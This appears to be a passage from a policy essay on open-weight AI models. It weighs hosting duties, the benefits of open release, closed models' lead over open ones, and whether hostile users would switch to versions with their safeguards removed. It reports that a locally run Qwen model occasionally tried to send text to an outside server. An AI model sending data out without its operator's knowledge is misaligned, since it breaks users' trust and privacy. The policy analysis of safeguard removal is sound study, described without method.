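Downloading a model is much easier than running it. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Just holding the compressed version in memory would take 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore use it through a company with a data centre, and that company can log requests, run classifiers and ban accounts just as Anthropic does.

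A government could require companies that host open-weight models to apply safeguards. For the largest models, this would restore much of the control that developers lose when they publish the weights, because the duty would apply to whoever operates the model. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models and argues for action where people distribute and evaluate them. It also wants governments to track the circulation of versions with their safeguards removed. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, already has some leverage over hosting companies through its licence. Companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could make safeguards a condition of that agreement.

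Smaller hosts fall outside that clause, and a host in a country with no such law could offer a stripped model to anyone with an account. These duties would not cover small models at all, since one with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on a laptop. The duties would therefore do most to control the most capable models, and nearly nothing to control a weaker one that can still discuss explosives.

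### What open release is good for

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation that runs its own copy can keep patients' records or legal files on its own machines and adapt the model to a particular job. No provider can alter or withdraw the model once the organisation depends on it. The Canadian hospital that would have lost Fable 5 in June could have gone on using an open-weight model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

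Hosting a model privately does not guarantee privacy if the computer is online. Colville describes tests by the research firm Cohere Labs in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running locally, very occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. Other security companies reproduced this and thought it was probably an accident of training. An organisation can block outside connections from a model it runs itself, which it can't do with a hosted service.

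Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. At list prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did less well. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to British firms that can't afford the big American laboratories' fees. Countries that will never train a leading model also have an interest in using one that no foreign government can switch off.

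Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody has reviewed for years. This helps defenders who are excluded from verified access. It also helps attackers, who need only one flaw, while defenders must find and repair all the important ones.

Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A clinic that summarises records doesn't need a model that can break into a network. Developers can therefore keep publishing ordinary models and hold back the few dangerous ones, and Chinese companies have started to do so. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

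Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that banning Chinese open models is futile because nobody could enforce the ban. That is probably true of models already in circulation, but less true of future ones, since only a few companies can train a model like K3.1 Pro and their governments can stop them from publishing it.

### Whether hostile users will simply move

Safeguards on hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude are most useful for preventing misuse of capabilities that open-weight models don't have yet. When an open model can do the task equally well, a refusal may do little to stop a hostile user, because he can download a version with its safeguards removed.

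Closed models lead open-weight models by only a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lead at about four months in May 2026. AISI measured a lead of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind overall.

When a new model can find software flaws that no earlier model could, companies can use its lead of a few months over open models to repair many of them. AISI calls this preparation time. Nobody can protect buildings against explosives or people against a new pathogen in four months, so the lead mostly postpones those dangers. For the everyday questions that former Boko Haram members described, such as how to repair a weapon, there may be no lead left.

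The objection also assumes that hostile users will switch to open models. Suppose a share *m* of the users a hosted service turns away do so, and they get a fraction *v* of the help the hosted service would have given them. The safeguards still prevent 1 − *mv* of the harm, which is close to zero only if nearly everyone switches and gets nearly as much help. If 60 per cent switch and get 70 per cent of the help, the safeguards prevent 58 per cent of the harm (1 − 0.6 × 0.7).

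Accounts from former members of Boko Haram's factions provide some evidence about *m*. Open-weight models were freely available for most of the period they described, yet the former members named six chatbot services and said they paid for subscriptions. A chatbot runs on any phone, whereas a large open model needs expensive hardware and someone to maintain it, which would be difficult to provide in one room with solar panels. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but anyone who uses its chatbot is using a hosted service.

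One weakness of this evidence is that the factions chose hosted services when they found refusals manageable, so they had little reason to look for alternatives. Better safeguards would give them a reason. Foreign trainers who already handed out laptops with encryption software could as easily add a small model with its safeguards removed, and the specialist units had engineers to maintain it. A lone teenager would probably find the switch harder, or not think of it. An estimate of *m* based on the years of weak safeguards is therefore likely to be too low for an organised group facing strong ones.

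A hostile user who switches to his own copy of a model may get worse answers, but he leaves no further record with a provider. A provider that turns away someone who seems to be planning an attack should therefore immediately assess what it already knows about him.
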